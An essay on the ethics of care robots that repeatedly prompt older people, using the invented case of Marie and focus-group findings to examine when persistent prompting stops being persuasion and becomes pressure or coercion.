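# Persuasion and coercion by social robots: when repeated prompting undermines the autonomy it is meant to support

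## The robot that keeps asking: a case and an argument

Social robots are physical machines that interact with people through speech, gesture and other social signals. Care robots, which are usually social robots, support people who need help with daily life or health. Much of that support is prompting, in which the robot asks, reminds or encourages a person to take a tablet, drink some water, or get up and walk. Developers hope this will let people keep living in their own homes. The ethical difficulty starts when the person does not want to do what the robot asks and the robot, which never tires, asks again.

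*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) discusses the difficulty through an invented case. Marie is 78, was widowed ten years ago and lives alone. She has leg ulcers, and a nurse visits once a week to change the dressings. She needs to move around as much as possible to help her circulation and keep the swelling down, so her robot, a Care-O-bot, suggests several times a day that she walk with it to the window and look out at the garden or the street. Marie ignores it because she is afraid of falling and finds walking uncomfortable. The nurse would also like her to go to the kitchen for her drinks and let the robot carry them back. Marie sends the robot alone instead, and drinks bottled water because it cannot bring her anything hot.

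The robot also reminds Marie when to take her antibiotics, and she is grateful for that. When she gets back to her chair, it tells her to put her leg up on the stool, which irritates her because she hardly ever forgets. She just likes to get comfortable first, and sometimes she takes the leg down again so that the cat can sit on her lap. Her ulcers are slow to heal. When the nurse asks whether she is moving around more, Marie always says that she is. The robot records how far she follows the regime, and visiting health professionals can look at the record.

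Herald-Star's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a similar robot in a real home. Several times a day, Robbie rolls out of a hallway into the living room of Brenda and Brian Marquis of New Hampshire and asks, "Do you want to exercise now?" Robbie is still unusual. A summary of the same story in ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) says the helpful, lifelike home robot is "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer.

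### The robot and the project behind it

*Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a social robot as one that is physically present and whose main purpose is to interact with people socially. The first condition excludes chatbots and on-screen characters, and the second excludes a rehabilitation device that only moves a patient's arm. Physical presence matters for a discussion of pressure because a robot can come into the room and stand there, and people tend to take advice more seriously from something in the room with them.

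Prompts like Marie's are common in this research. Xu and colleagues found 39 studies in which social robots tried to change people's health behaviour, 30 of them published since 2019. Of the 39 studies, 22 targeted physical activity. In 15 of the 39, the robot made direct suggestions, such as "It would be a good idea to drink some water now."

Marie's Care-O-bot comes from the ACCOMPANY project. According to *Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, it ran from October 2011 to September 2014 under the University of Hertfordshire and cost about €4.8 million, of which the EU paid €3.7 million. The partners took an existing robot, the Care-O-bot 3, which moves around on its own and has an arm and a tray with a touch screen, and linked it to a home full of sensors. The intended user lived alone and was mentally able, but had a body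 and memory that were beginning to decline and might soon have to give up the house. The partners hoped to delay the move into a care home, according to AGE Platform Europe's *ACCOMPANY* page.

Besides fetching and carrying, the project promised "re-ablement", meaning that the user would regain the ability to do certain tasks alone. According to its description on CORDIS, the user was also "not to be dominated by the technology". The engineers tried to combine these aims in a scenario where the robot pointed out on its screen that the user had gone some time without a drink and offered to fetch one *with* the user.

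The partners completed 101 user tests in the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom, but ACCOMPANY's *Project Final Report* says the robot was still far from working unaided in an older person's daily life. Marie's robot is therefore a projection of what such a machine might do, and nobody had lived with one for months when Draper and Sorell wrote the case.

The robot has little power over Marie. It can encourage her in words, and it might refuse an order, such as to fetch the water, so that she has to get up. *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) explains that the designers also gave it a simple face on the tablet, which could show "worry" about the user or "displeasure" at impatience. Refusing to help and showing displeasure both put pressure on a person, but neither involves repeated asking. In Marie's case as written, the robot tries to get her to the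 window only by asking her several times a day.

### Autonomy, independence and enablement

Draper and Sorell did the ethical research for ACCOMPANY, and they proposed six values for the design of such robots. Three of them bear on Marie. Autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices and lead one's life by them. Independence is being able to act on those choices without much help from others. Enablement is the process of gaining or regaining abilities that daily life requires. (In their earlier paper Sorell and Draper define enablement more loosely, as having the means to realise one's choices. The later sense fits a robot that tries to get someone walking.)

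Much talk of "independent living" confuses autonomy with independence. Sorell and Draper distinguish them with the example of a sailor. A man who freely chooses a life at sea, but can only live it if a shipping company hires him, has chosen autonomously, but he would need his own boat to be an independent sailor. Similarly, older people often continue to make their own decisions while relying more and more on others to carry them out.

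Marie can decide for herself. Nothing in the case suggests that she cannot understand what the nurse tells her, and she has reasons, good or bad, for staying in her chair. Draper and Sorell would ask how people would treat a middle-aged woman who neglected her physiotherapy. People might nag her, but they would still think the decision was hers, and age alone does not change that.

Marie's independence is harder to judge. She runs her own home, but she relies on a machine to bring her drinks. If the robot is a tool, like a walking frame, it makes her less dependent on other people. Sorell and Draper tend toward this view when they count robots as a remedy for physical weakness. But someone who stops fetching things for herself can lose the ability to do so and then need more care than before, so a robot that carries out Marie's choice now may leave her less independent later.

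The walks to the window are meant to promote enablement by keeping her legs working and letting the ulcers heal. Here enablement conflicts with autonomy, because she can get the benefit only by doing something she has decided not to do.

The antibiotics are different because Marie already means to take them, so the robot is only reminding her in the strict sense. Draper and Sorell compare a robot that announces the hour like an alarm clock with one that checks whether the tablet has gone and speaks up only if it has not. The second gives the user a chance to remember for herself, so it may do more for enablement, though it requires more monitoring. With the leg stool, the first sort of robot seems to annoy someone who would have managed well with the second.

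Marie has not forgotten the window, so the robot's suggestion about it is not a reminder and should not be defended on the grounds that reminders are useful. The suggestion is also the one clear case of persistence in her day, because the robot repeats it after she has ignored it.

When the values conflict, Sorell and Draper normally give priority to autonomy. They make an exception for threats to life and serious harm, but they define "serious" narrowly, so an older person may choose to risk a week of bruises rather than stay seated. It isn't obvious whether slow-healing ulcers would count as serious. They also ask whether a robot may coerce someone back into greater independence, and suggest that the answer may depend on what the person agreed to when the robot arrived.

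### The argument

Persuasion offers a person reasons that they are free to reject. Manipulation influences people by bypassing their judgement or exploiting their weaknesses. The kind that matters most here is manipulative pressure, which makes refusal difficult or tiring without amounting to coercion. Coercion gets someone to act by force, or by threatening to leave them worse off if they refuse.

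Draper and Sorell give only one sentence of the original work to the claim that persistence can turn into coercion. They note that some people in their focus groups liked the idea of a helper that does not become exhausted or demoralised. They then add that tirelessness could be a drawback if it only wore the user down until she complied, "as this would be coercion not persuasion", and would undermine autonomy. They had been more careful two years earlier in a report for the project, *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (Draper and Sorell, 2014), where they wrote that wearing someone down without changing their mind "might be regarded as coercive". They thought it a clearer case of coercion if the robot gives no reasons.

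Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. A robot can repeat a prompt without tiring.
2. Enough repetition makes some people comply who have not been convinced.
3. Compliance gained in that way is coerced.
4. Coerced compliance undermines autonomy.
5. So a robot that prompts a person for the sake of autonomy can undermine that person's autonomy.

These steps are a reconstruction. Draper and Sorell never set them out like this and might want to qualify some of them, but their sentence depends on each one. Separating the steps shows what kind of support each requires. The fifth is the conclusion. The first two are empirical, so engineers and psychologists could find out whether they are true. The third and fourth are conceptual, and no experiment will settle them unless we first decide what coercion and autonomy are.

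Step 1 is close to a plain fact about machines. The nurse sees Marie once a week. If "several times a day" means four, the robot invites her to the window 28 times between visits, in the same voice on the last day as on the first. Draper and Sorell point out that the robot has to recharge and that a user might switch it off. Someone also has to program the robot to persist, and could equally program it to stop after two attempts. But step 1 claims only that a robot can persist, so these limits don't refute it.

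Step 2 is less secure, and Marie's case as written is no evidence for it, because she holds out. She ignores the robot, tells the nurse a small lie and stays where she is. But suppose the story continues, and in the third week she gets up and goes to the window. Perhaps the robot mentioned the swelling and she thought it over. Perhaps she had been meaning to go for days, and this prompt came at a good moment. Or she may have gone only so that the robot would leave her alone for an hour, with her view of walking unchanged. Only this last version falls under step 2, but a floor sensor would register the same walk in all three. A test of the step therefore has to measure what people think as well as what they do.

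Most of the philosophical dispute is about step 3. Under the definition given above, coercion requires force or a threat, and a robot that asks a fifth time does not seem to use either. Draper and Sorell use a wider definition, forcing someone to do or accept something "against their wishes", and allow that it might include some forms of manipulation. A wider definition makes step 3 easier to defend but step 4 harder, because step 4 must then hold for everything the definition covers, including some fairly mild pressure. An argument that used "coerced" in the wide sense in step 3 and the narrow sense in step 4 would be invalid. A critic of persistent robots could instead drop the word "coerced" and say that the robot puts manipulative pressure on Marie, but would then have to show separately that such pressure undermines autonomy, and how badly.

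For an adult like Marie, step 4 may well be almost true by definition. Draper and Sorell hold that coercion undermines autonomy even when it benefits the person coerced, but they limit this claim to people with the mental capacity to make the decision. Force can still harm someone who has lost that capacity, by causing pain, fear or distrust, but it does not wrong them in the same way. Time also complicates step 4, because a push that overrides Marie's choice this afternoon might leave her with more choices in the spring.

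All of this carries over to the conclusion, which also introduces the purpose of the prompting. The window prompts aim directly at enablement and serve autonomy only indirectly, on the assumption that Marie will be able to live more as she chooses if she can walk. Draper and Sorell can make that assumption because they treat autonomy as the value that organises the others, and because ACCOMPANY's robot was there to keep people in charge of their own lives. A health service that aimed only to heal ulcers could run the same prompts on the same schedule and might wrong Marie just as much, but it would not be defeating its own purpose.

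## What older people and carers said about a persistent robot

Draper and Sorell's sentence about wearing a person down appears in the middle of their report on what potential users of care robots thought, so readers could easily assume the users said it. It matters whether they did, because older people are well placed to judge whether repeated prompting feels like advice or pressure, even though their judgment cannot settle what coercion is.

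### The study

Draper and Sorell and their partners in the ACCOMPANY project held 21 focus groups with 123 people. Each group contained only one kind of participant: older people aged 62 to 95, informal carers such as relatives and friends, or formal carers, who are trained and paid. Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014), in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, list the size of every group, and the sizes add up like this:

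| Country | Older people | Informal carers | Formal carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 19 (3 groups) | 15 (3 groups) | 18 (3 groups) |
| Netherlands | 10 (2 groups) | 11 (2 groups) | 14 (2 groups) |
| United Kingdom | 26 (4 groups) | 4 (1 group) | 6 (1 group) |
| Total | 55 (9 groups) | 30 (6 groups) | 38 (6 groups) |

Only 10 of the 68 carers took part in Britain, so the findings about carers mostly concern France and the Netherlands. Several of the older people had also been carers. Jenkins and Draper (2015) report in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* that most participants came from user panels that ACCOMPANY had already set up, and that some had attended earlier sessions of the project. People who join a robot project's panel are probably more open to robots than other people are.

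Every group discussed the same four invented scenarios, including Marie's. Once a month, Frank, who is 89, talks with a childhood friend about fishing. His daughter worries that the friend may die and wants the robot to encourage Frank to join an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to be making new friends. Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and plays poker online through his robot. His daughters-in-law want it to block the poker site and to alert them whenever he falls. Nina's robot refuses to help her when she is rude. Only Marie's robot clearly repeats a prompt that the person has ignored, so most of the study's evidence about persistence comes from the discussions of her.

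The team recorded and transcribed all the discussions, then translated six of the fifteen French and Dutch transcripts into English, one for each kind of group in each country. Draper and Sorell coded these six and the six British transcripts, labelling passages by theme. They looked for the six values they had already proposed and for anything new. The French and Dutch facilitators coded the other nine transcripts in the original languages and noted evidence that went against the emerging findings.

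The procedure has some weaknesses. The team chose transcripts for translation because they shared many themes with the rest, so Draper and Sorell were less likely to read unusual ones themselves. They report a high degree of agreement between the two coders, but Jenkins and Draper say that nobody measured it formally. Draper and Sorell concede that writing scenarios to bring out conflicts between their values "will almost certainly have biased the results". As is normal in qualitative research, they do not count how many people held each view, so "some participants" could mean two people or thirty. The participants were also imagining what Marie would or should put up with, rather than describing life with such a robot.

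### How the groups settled the conflicts

Participants tended to treat the scenarios as practical problems and look for a solution that gave everyone something. According to Draper and Sorell, older people did this through compromise, informal carers through persuasion, and formal carers through negotiation.

Participants suggested small, practical compromises. One older person would let Frank's daughter show him "just a taste" of the forum and then back off if he disliked it. Draper, Sorell and colleagues report two more in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, which covers only the older people's groups. A Dutch participant wanted the user to be able to tell the robot that she was watching something and would walk in an hour and a half. A British participant suggested that the robot carry a flask to get round the problem of hot drinks.

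The formal carers' negotiation could be similar to the Dutch suggestion. One carer thought that people should be able to shift the robot's timetable a little, so that six o'clock need not mean exactly six o'clock. In both, the user can say "not now" and the robot accepts it, which Marie's robot, as written, does not allow.

Draper and Sorell illustrate the informal carers' use of persuasion with a trick in which Frank's daughter could pretend to press the wrong button on the robot, so that he came across the forum as if by chance. They attribute the idea to an informal carer, but the quotation is labelled as coming from a French group of older people, and the paper on those groups includes the same remark. The styles are therefore less clearly divided between the groups than they appear. The trick is also mild manipulation rather than persuasion in the strict sense, because it offers Frank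 no reason to join and depends on deceiving him.

Draper and colleagues write that participants believed strongly in respecting older people's autonomy, yet generally advocated "persuasion that came close to coercion", including deception. So the participants did not object to pressure as such, at least when it came from a daughter.

The groups differed more over what should happen when talking failed. Older people tended to think the older person's wishes should then prevail. Informal carers expected they might have to give in. Formal carers accepted that they could not force an agreement, but conceded less. One of them would tell Louis he had to accept the fall alerts, "else we can't support you staying at home any more", which is closer to an ultimatum than a negotiation.

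Formal carers also tended to think that forcing older people was pointless because it would not work. Draper and colleagues suspected that some of them might approve of force if it did work. If so, their restraint is a poor safeguard, because a robot that can outlast the person's resistance removes their reason for holding back.

### What participants said about persistence

Draper and Sorell cite a French informal carer as evidence that some participants valued a robot's tirelessness. The carer compared a home help's two or three hours a week with the ten hours a day a robot can work, and said, "That doesn't bother it." The carer was praising the robot's availability and did not mention refusals. Someone could easily want a helper on hand all day without wanting it to ask again after they refuse.

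The paper on the older people's groups contains a clearer endorsement of persistence. One French participant, who had also thought of the wrong-button trick, thought that if Marie truly needed the exercise, the robot would "have to keep saying things" to get her moving, as a nurse or physiotherapist does. Another member of the same group, also discussing Marie, said of older people that "if they say no it should be no". The published quotations don't show which view was more common.

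Participants often gave the robot a job, such as servant, nurse or companion, and judged it by the standards of that job. A servant should do as it is told, whereas a nurse may press a patient. Some also thought that Marie owed the robot a little attention because she had agreed to have it. But the French participant's endorsement depended on Marie really needing to walk, and a robot cannot meet that condition just by looking or sounding like a nurse.

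The objection closest to the sentence about coercion came from an older person in Birmingham. The participant had "a slight problem with this nagging" if the robot could keep prompting Marie because it knew she had not moved, and was presumably recording that too. The participant found this "very Big Brother-ish", as if to say "we're going to catch you out if you try and lie to us".

Most of this complaint is about surveillance. Marie lies to her nurse, and the robot's record could expose her. The speaker does not suggest that Marie would give in and walk. A robot could nag her ten times a day without keeping a record that would expose her, or ask only once and still be Big Brother-ish because it told the nurse the result. It isn't clear from the quotation which of these the speaker would mind more. A designer cannot simply remove both faults, because the robot has to monitor Marie to know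 when she has already walked and needs no prompt.

Other older people minded the records less. A second member of the same Birmingham group was comfortable with a robot that recorded movements and reported them to someone who would use their discretion. Jenkins and Draper were surprised to find that the older people's groups were the most willing of the three to have the robot monitor the user's health. Still, other people have also connected being prompted with feeling watched. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) cites research on smart speakers in which people had more privacy concerns when the speakers intervened without being asked, because they worried about constant listening.

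Draper and Sorell describe wearing someone down as coercion, but none of the participants they quote do. Participants did worry that a robot might force Marie to cooperate. Some imagined it turning off or blocking the television until she put her leg up, and a Dutch informal carer was uneasy about a robot that would refuse to do things unless she walked with it. However, a robot could do any of this after asking only once. The study is therefore good evidence that people dislike the idea of a robot with power over its user, but it does little to show that they regard repetition itself as coercive.

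Draper and Sorell report that participants thought the pressure had to be time-limited, and that the older person's will had to prevail in the end. Part of the reason was that the user might depend on the robot. If it kept refusing to fetch Marie's drinks so that she would get them herself, she might become dehydrated. This is a good reason to limit how long a robot may withhold help, but it does not apply to a robot that only talks about the view from the window.

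No participant quoted by the researchers proposed a limit in days or prompts. The closest was a Dutch older person who thought Frank should try the forum and, if he still disliked it "after a couple of times", the robot should be changed back. Participants wanted limits on pressure from people too. Draper and colleagues describe the human pressure that participants accepted in similar terms, as something the older person could resist with some effort and that would not go on indefinitely.

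Draper and Sorell conclude that a care robot designed to be persuasive may be preferable to one designed to be persistent. By this point in the paper they are more cautious, writing only that tirelessness "can be associated with coercion". Their advice is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with their finding that participants doubted whether a robot could persuade anyone. A Dutch informal carer predicted that their father would not agree to walk and would be more likely to say "switch that device off". Many participants assumed that a human would have to do the convincing.

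If they were right, designers cannot simply replace persistence with persuasion, and people who complied because a robot kept asking would probably do so without being convinced. That would support the second step of the argument. But the father who switches the robot off has not complied, so the same scepticism also suggests that such compliance might not be common.

The doubt about persuasion is probably the most dated part of the study. In 2014, Draper and colleagues thought they were some way from building a robot as good with words as the one in the film *Robot and Frank*. Conversational software has improved greatly since then, and a robot that could discuss Marie's fear of falling with her is no longer far-fetched.

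### Why repetition seemed acceptable from a human

A robot, like a person, can be both persuasive and persistent. One French formal carer, discussing Marie, treated persistence as part of what distinguishes a professional from a machine. The carer said that a care worker can "stimulate, encourage and repeat all these requests", and can "explain again and again" why the person has to get up and walk. This carer was praising human behaviour very close to what Draper and Sorell worry about in a robot.

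Unlike the robot, a carer can explain a request and listen to the reply. Listening may matter more, because by the tenth visit Marie already knows why she should walk. A British informal carer, talking about Nina, said that a person would have to explain the task, demonstrate it and see whether she was able to do it at all. If a nurse asks Marie again and hears that she is afraid of falling, the nurse can offer her an arm, whereas the robot repeats its invitation to the window.

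Human carers also have less time to persist than a robot does. Some formal carers in the groups complained that they had too little time with their clients. When a nurse spends several minutes of a short visit on walking, Marie can infer that the nurse thinks it important, and then she has the rest of the week to herself. Nobody in the groups said this, but it fits what the carers said about time. Marie can infer much less from a robot's repeated prompts, because prompting takes the robot almost no effort and it could prompt her just as often about something trivial.

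The apparent difference between repetition by a human and by a robot may instead reflect who was speaking. The French carer was a professional describing a professional's skills, and perhaps defending the job. None of the older people quoted describes what it is like when a human carer asks again and again. The French participant who wanted the robot to keep prompting like a nurse apparently saw no great difference between the two. To find out whether people tolerate repetition better from a human, researchers would need to have a person and a robot make the same repeated request, with the same reasons, and then ask the recipients how they felt about it.

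### Older people's views in other studies

Łukasik, Tobis and colleagues (2018), in *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?*, surveyed 252 people in five European countries, half of them aged 65 or over. They showed respondents a photograph of a care robot and asked how far they agreed with three statements about what such a robot should do. Among older respondents, 67.5% agreed that it should remind an older person to eat or drink, compared with 89.2% of younger ones. Most respondents in both groups wanted the robot to give advice on healthy eating (77.8% of older and 83.3% of younger respondents) and to monitor how much its owner ate and drank (69.8% and 73.0%), and the age groups did not differ significantly on either statement.

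Łukasik and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. A reminder can sound like an order, and needing one for something as basic as eating can feel like admitting defeat. The older respondents were also independent and may have seen no use for reminders. Finally, they were thinking about a robot in their own lives, while the younger respondents were thinking about one for somebody else. This last difference is surely real, but if it were the whole explanation, there should have been a similar gap over monitoring, and there was not. Something about reminders in particular seems to have put some older people off.

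Participants in Draper and Sorell's groups, by contrast, found reminders to take medicine fairly uncontroversial. The two results are compatible because people of any age forget tablets, but forgetting to eat may seem a sign of decline.

Łukasik and colleagues surveyed a convenience sample, and the two age groups came from different mixes of countries, with no younger respondents from France. The statement about reminders did not specify how often the robot would give them. Frequency came up only in the free comments, where respondents did not want the robot to become a burden, for example by reminding them too often or at the wrong moment. About two thirds of the older respondents still accepted the reminders.

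More recent studies have touched on persistence without examining it directly. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) covers residents, their relatives and caregivers. One relative thought that a robot must be able to motivate a resident for therapy, but added, "It should motivate but not decide." All three groups ranked residents' autonomy above care, although caregivers wanted safety to come first in some cases, such as when a resident meant to walk back to their room alone. One resident preferred to go back alone so as not to "burden" the robot too much. A resident that considerate towards a robot might also find it hard to keep refusing it, even if everybody agreed that the decision was the resident's.

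The healthcare professionals in *The expected benefits of using social robots* expected reminders to make residents more self-reliant. One described telling residents at seven in the morning that bingo was at half past two, but they had forgotten by the afternoon. She or he said a signal from a robot a quarter or half an hour beforehand would be "fantastic" for some of them. Such a reminder also repeats a message, but one the resident has forgotten, unlike the invitations to Marie's window.

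Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter (2026), in *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, interviewed 13 older people using a virtual-reality model of a smart home. Humanoid robots fitted the role the researchers call the Warden, which offers oversight without attachment, while a robotic cat and Amazon's Alexa fitted the role of Pet. A humanoid's prompts might therefore feel more like supervision, though the interviews covered the roles people gave to different machines and did not test repeated prompts.

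Talking with a robot does not seem to be stressful in itself. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 35 people aged 70 or over talk to a small humanoid robot and to a human. Overall stress did not differ significantly between the two, and heart rates were slightly lower with the robot. However, few participants wanted the robot to give them attention. Each person met the robot once, for a scripted conversation, so the experiment does not show how they would feel after weeks of prompts.

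Hofstede, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues (2025), in *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, placed prompting robots in people's homes in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands for two to six weeks in 2022. The robot sat on a table and spoke reminders and suggestions that caregivers had set. It prompted users about meals at least three times a day, with no upper limit on the number of prompts, and could not respond to anything they said. In earlier trials, users had wanted to be able to mute it.

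The older people said they always followed the reminders, but they did not find the robot persuasive, and the Swiss users rated its influence at only 1.8 out of 7. This is probably because people do not need persuading to do things like eat lunch, though a critic could read it as compliance without conviction, which the second step of the argument predicts. Caregivers could also see in an app how users had responded to the prompts, which may have encouraged users to say they had done as asked. To test the second step, the study would have needed the robot to keep prompting people to do something they had already turned down.

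## Persuasion: giving reasons and accepting a refusal

The older people in that field study did not find the robot persuasive, but they may have meant only that it never changed their minds. The argument about persistence needs a more precise definition of persuasion, because a robot that invites Marie to the window for the fifth time in a day could be persuading her, coercing her or doing something in between.

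Persuasion requires both reasons and the freedom to reject them, and a robot can provide one without the other. It could give Marie excellent reasons but keep asking all afternoon after she refuses, or it could ask once, give no reason and accept her answer.

### Between convincing and manipulating

Philosophers have discussed this mostly in connection with persuasive technology, meaning devices built to change what users think or do. In *Moralische Maschinen?*, Spahn (2011) begins by noting that the English "persuade" covers two German verbs, *überzeugen* (to convince someone) and *überreden* (to talk someone into something), which has a worse reputation. Spahn places persuasion between the extremes of convincing people and forcing them. In an English paper, *And lead us (not) into persuasion…?*, Spahn puts manipulation at the far end instead of force.

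Spahn uses discourse ethics, a theory associated with Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel that bases moral rules on the conditions of honest argument. Habermas distinguishes communicative ways of changing what people do, in which they try to reach a shared conviction and either side may persuade the other, from strategic ways, in which people use whatever works. A nurse could get Marie to walk to the kitchen by convincing her that fetching her own drinks would do her good, or by hiding the bottled water.

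According to Habermas, anyone who speaks to another person in earnest implicitly claims that the message is understandable, true, sincere and suited to the situation. Spahn applies these four claims to devices. An electricity meter that exaggerated a household's consumption would probably save more power, but its readings would be untrue. By the same standard, Marie's robot must not overstate the swelling in her leg. Spahn adds that users can check a figure more easily than social feedback, such as an on-screen character exclaiming "Super!" The "worry" on the face of ACCOMPANY's robot is also harder to check than a figure.

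It is doubtful that a machine can be sincere, so Spahn looks for sincerity in the people who design, sell or install it, and asks whether they are acting in the user's interest. Repetition is a problem mainly for the last claim, that the message suits the situation. The robot's sixth invitation can be as clear, true and well meant as its first and still be inappropriate. Spahn finds this claim the hardest to judge and gives no general rule for it, because it depends too much on the particular case.

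Spahn thinks human and technological persuasion differ mainly in direction. When the nurse tries to persuade Marie to walk, Marie can argue back that she should rest. Most devices persuade in one direction only. Nickel and Spahn argue in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology* that this matters because in symmetrical communication each party can weigh the other's reasons and answer them. The answer may be private, so Marie can consider the robot's point without arguing with it, but she must be able to argue. One-way communication is harmless when it only informs people, as a road sign does. Nickel and Spahn object to using it to change someone's behaviour, because whether that person agrees is then "purely incidental".

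To make devices less one-sided, Spahn suggests that users should always be able to switch off, ignore or adjust the persuasive features, including how often and how persistently the device tries to persuade. This would give Marie some control over the robot's persistence, but a setting she chose earlier contains no information about why she refuses a later prompt.

### How much reasoning persuasion requires

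Philosophers often define persuasion roughly as influence through reasons. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* points out that this definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily call persuasion. A warm nurse may get Marie out of her chair when a cold nurse using the same arguments would fail, and few people would call the warm nurse manipulative.

Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, therefore allows persuasion to work through emotion, authority or the way a choice is framed. But the influence must not significantly block or burden any option, the person must know that she is being influenced and how, and the influence must serve her interests and fit her goals. Marie's window prompts are overt enough, but it isn't clear that they fit her goals, because she wants to stay in her chair and presumably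 also wants her ulcers to heal.

Smids (2011), in *Toward a Philosophy and Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, proposes an intermediate view using the elaboration likelihood model from psychology. In this model, a message can change someone's mind by a central route, where she thinks about the arguments, or by a peripheral route, where she responds to superficial cues such as the speaker's likeability. Smids argues that persuasion must leave the central route open, even if the hearer does not take it. If Marie gets up because she likes the robot's voice, the robot has still persuaded her, provided she could have thought about the swelling instead.

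This fits everyday life better than the strict definition, since nobody weighs every suggestion. But it is a weak test for repeated prompting. Marie understands the case for walking as well at the fifth prompt as at the first, so the central route is still open to her and the fifth prompt could pass as persuasion. (Smids discusses voluntariness separately, in *The Voluntariness of Persuasive Technology*.) A person worn out by prompts might think less clearly, but that would have to be shown for that person. To rule out mere repetition, the definition also needs a condition on what the persuader does after hearing "no".

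### Finding out why someone refuses

Draper and Sorell supply such a condition. They write that persuasion between adults follows "a norm of giving reasons", and that a person who accepts those reasons cooperates autonomously. The norm also requires the persuader to find out why the other person disagrees and take that seriously, not just assume that she is stubborn or timid. This warning is relevant because carers in their focus groups tended to see older people as resistant to change.

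Draper and Sorell use the norm to criticise a style of coaxing they call "let's do it together". Other writers had worried that robots that look like toys could infantilise older people. Draper and Sorell think a robot can do so through what it proposes, even without a sing-song voice. Adults get children to do things by offering to join in, assuming that the child has no real reason to refuse and only lacks encouragement. Someone who uses the same method on an older person may never engage with their reasons for refusing.

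Their two examples show that the same offer of company, in the same words, can be acceptable or not depending on why the person doesn't want to go. If someone avoids the park because she is afraid of tripping, an offer to walk with her and lend an arm addresses her fear. If she says that she dislikes walking in the rain, an offer to walk with her doesn't address her objection, because she would still get wet.

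Marie's robot makes this kind of offer when it suggests that she walk to the window *with* it. ACCOMPANY's engineers gave the robot a similar line about fetching a drink. Marie is afraid of falling, so company could be the right answer if the robot can steady her. In another scenario, the same model supports Louis when he gets up from his chair. But Marie also finds walking uncomfortable, and company doesn't change that. As the case is written, the robot never asks whether fear or discomfort is keeping her in the chair, so its offer would meet her objection only by chance.

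Draper and Sorell go further and suggest that a robot's "let's do it together" might always be patronising. Adults who get together to exercise all want the result and find it hard to achieve alone, but a robot rolls to the window without effort and cannot appreciate the purpose of the walk.

The norm also carries a risk, because requiring the robot to find out why Marie refuses could justify questioning her every time she does. Marie does not owe a machine her reasons several times a day, even if autonomy requires a willingness to give other people reasons for what one does, a view Kropf (2025) discusses in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*. Asking her once is a courtesy, but if she would rather not explain, the robot should treat that as her answer.

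### Six prompts in one day

Suppose Marie's robot could say more than it does in the original case, and it spoke to her six times in one day. The nurse has measured Marie's leg and found more swelling than last week, but Marie does not know this yet.

| Time | The robot's prompt | Marie's response | Kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | "It's time for your antibiotic." | Takes it | Reminder |
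| 10:00 | "Your leg is more swollen than last week. A walk to the window would help." | "No, I might fall." | New reason |
| 11:30 | "You can hold on to me, and there is a chair by the window." | "Thank you, but walking hurts. I'm staying here today." | Answer to her objection |
| 14:00 | "Would you like to come to the window?" | "No." | Bare repetition |
| 15:30 | "Would you like to come to the window?" | Ignores it | Bare repetition |
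| 17:00 | "Come on, Marie, let's go and see the garden together!" | Ignores it | Bare repetition in new words |

The 9:00 prompt is only a reminder. The prompts at 10:00 and 11:30 are persuasion even by the strict definition, although neither works. One tells her something relevant that she did not know, and the other addresses the fear she has just mentioned.

At 11:30 Marie raises a second objection, pain, and says that her decision holds for the day. None of the afternoon prompts addresses either point. If the robot had offered to ask the nurse about pain relief before walks, it would have been persuading her again. The 17:00 prompt sounds friendlier than the one at 15:30 but gives no more reason to walk, and it is the kind of coaxing that Draper and Sorell criticise. By their norm, the robot stopped persuading Marie before lunch, though by Smids's definition it may have continued until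 17:00, since she could have reconsidered at any point. Draper and Sorell's stricter norm is more useful here because it separates the 11:30 prompt, which responds to Marie, from the later ones, which do not.

The robot can sometimes repeat itself and still be persuading Marie. If she had dozed off at ten and never heard about the swelling, repeating the message at half past ten would give her the reason for the first time. Or suppose she takes a painkiller at four and walking no longer hurts by five. Her stated objection no longer applies, so the robot can fairly ask again, although it should mention the painkiller so that she knows why it is asking.

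Repeated prompting is harder to judge when the person forgets. If Marie had forgotten by the afternoon that the nurse found her leg more swollen, repeating it would give her back a reason to consider. But she might also have forgotten that she refused. A robot that remembered everything could keep asking a forgetful person until she happened to say yes. To be fair to Marie, it would have to remind her both that her leg is more swollen and that she said in the morning that walking hurt.

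In each of these cases, Marie's knowledge or situation has changed, and the robot has to be able to detect the change. As described, Marie's robot apparently registers only whether she has moved, so it could not tell whether she is asleep or has decided to stay put.

Some people also need time to think, which is a fair reason for the robot to raise something a second time but a poor reason to raise it a fifth. Marie, for example, might dismiss a remark at ten in the morning and take it seriously when the robot repeats it at two.

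### Whether a robot can give reasons

All this assumes that a robot can persuade. *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare*, a framework for designing such robots, cites the psychological view that persuasion requires a persuader who acts on purpose. Linder (2014), in *Are Persuasive Technologies Really Able to Communicate?*, replies to Spahn that machines have no intentions, so a persuasive device is only a medium through which an engineer, a designer or the authority that installs it speaks to the user. On this view, the robot that mentions Marie's swelling is not giving her a reason, because it says what it is programmed to say and, programmed differently, would have told her that her leg was fine.

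A robot that lacks intentions can still present someone with a good reason, because a reason can be good whoever gives it. Marie could read in a leaflet that walking reduces swelling and think it over just as independently as if a nurse had told her. Linder's own account also leaves room for a person who gives the reason, namely the nurse or designer whose message the robot carries.

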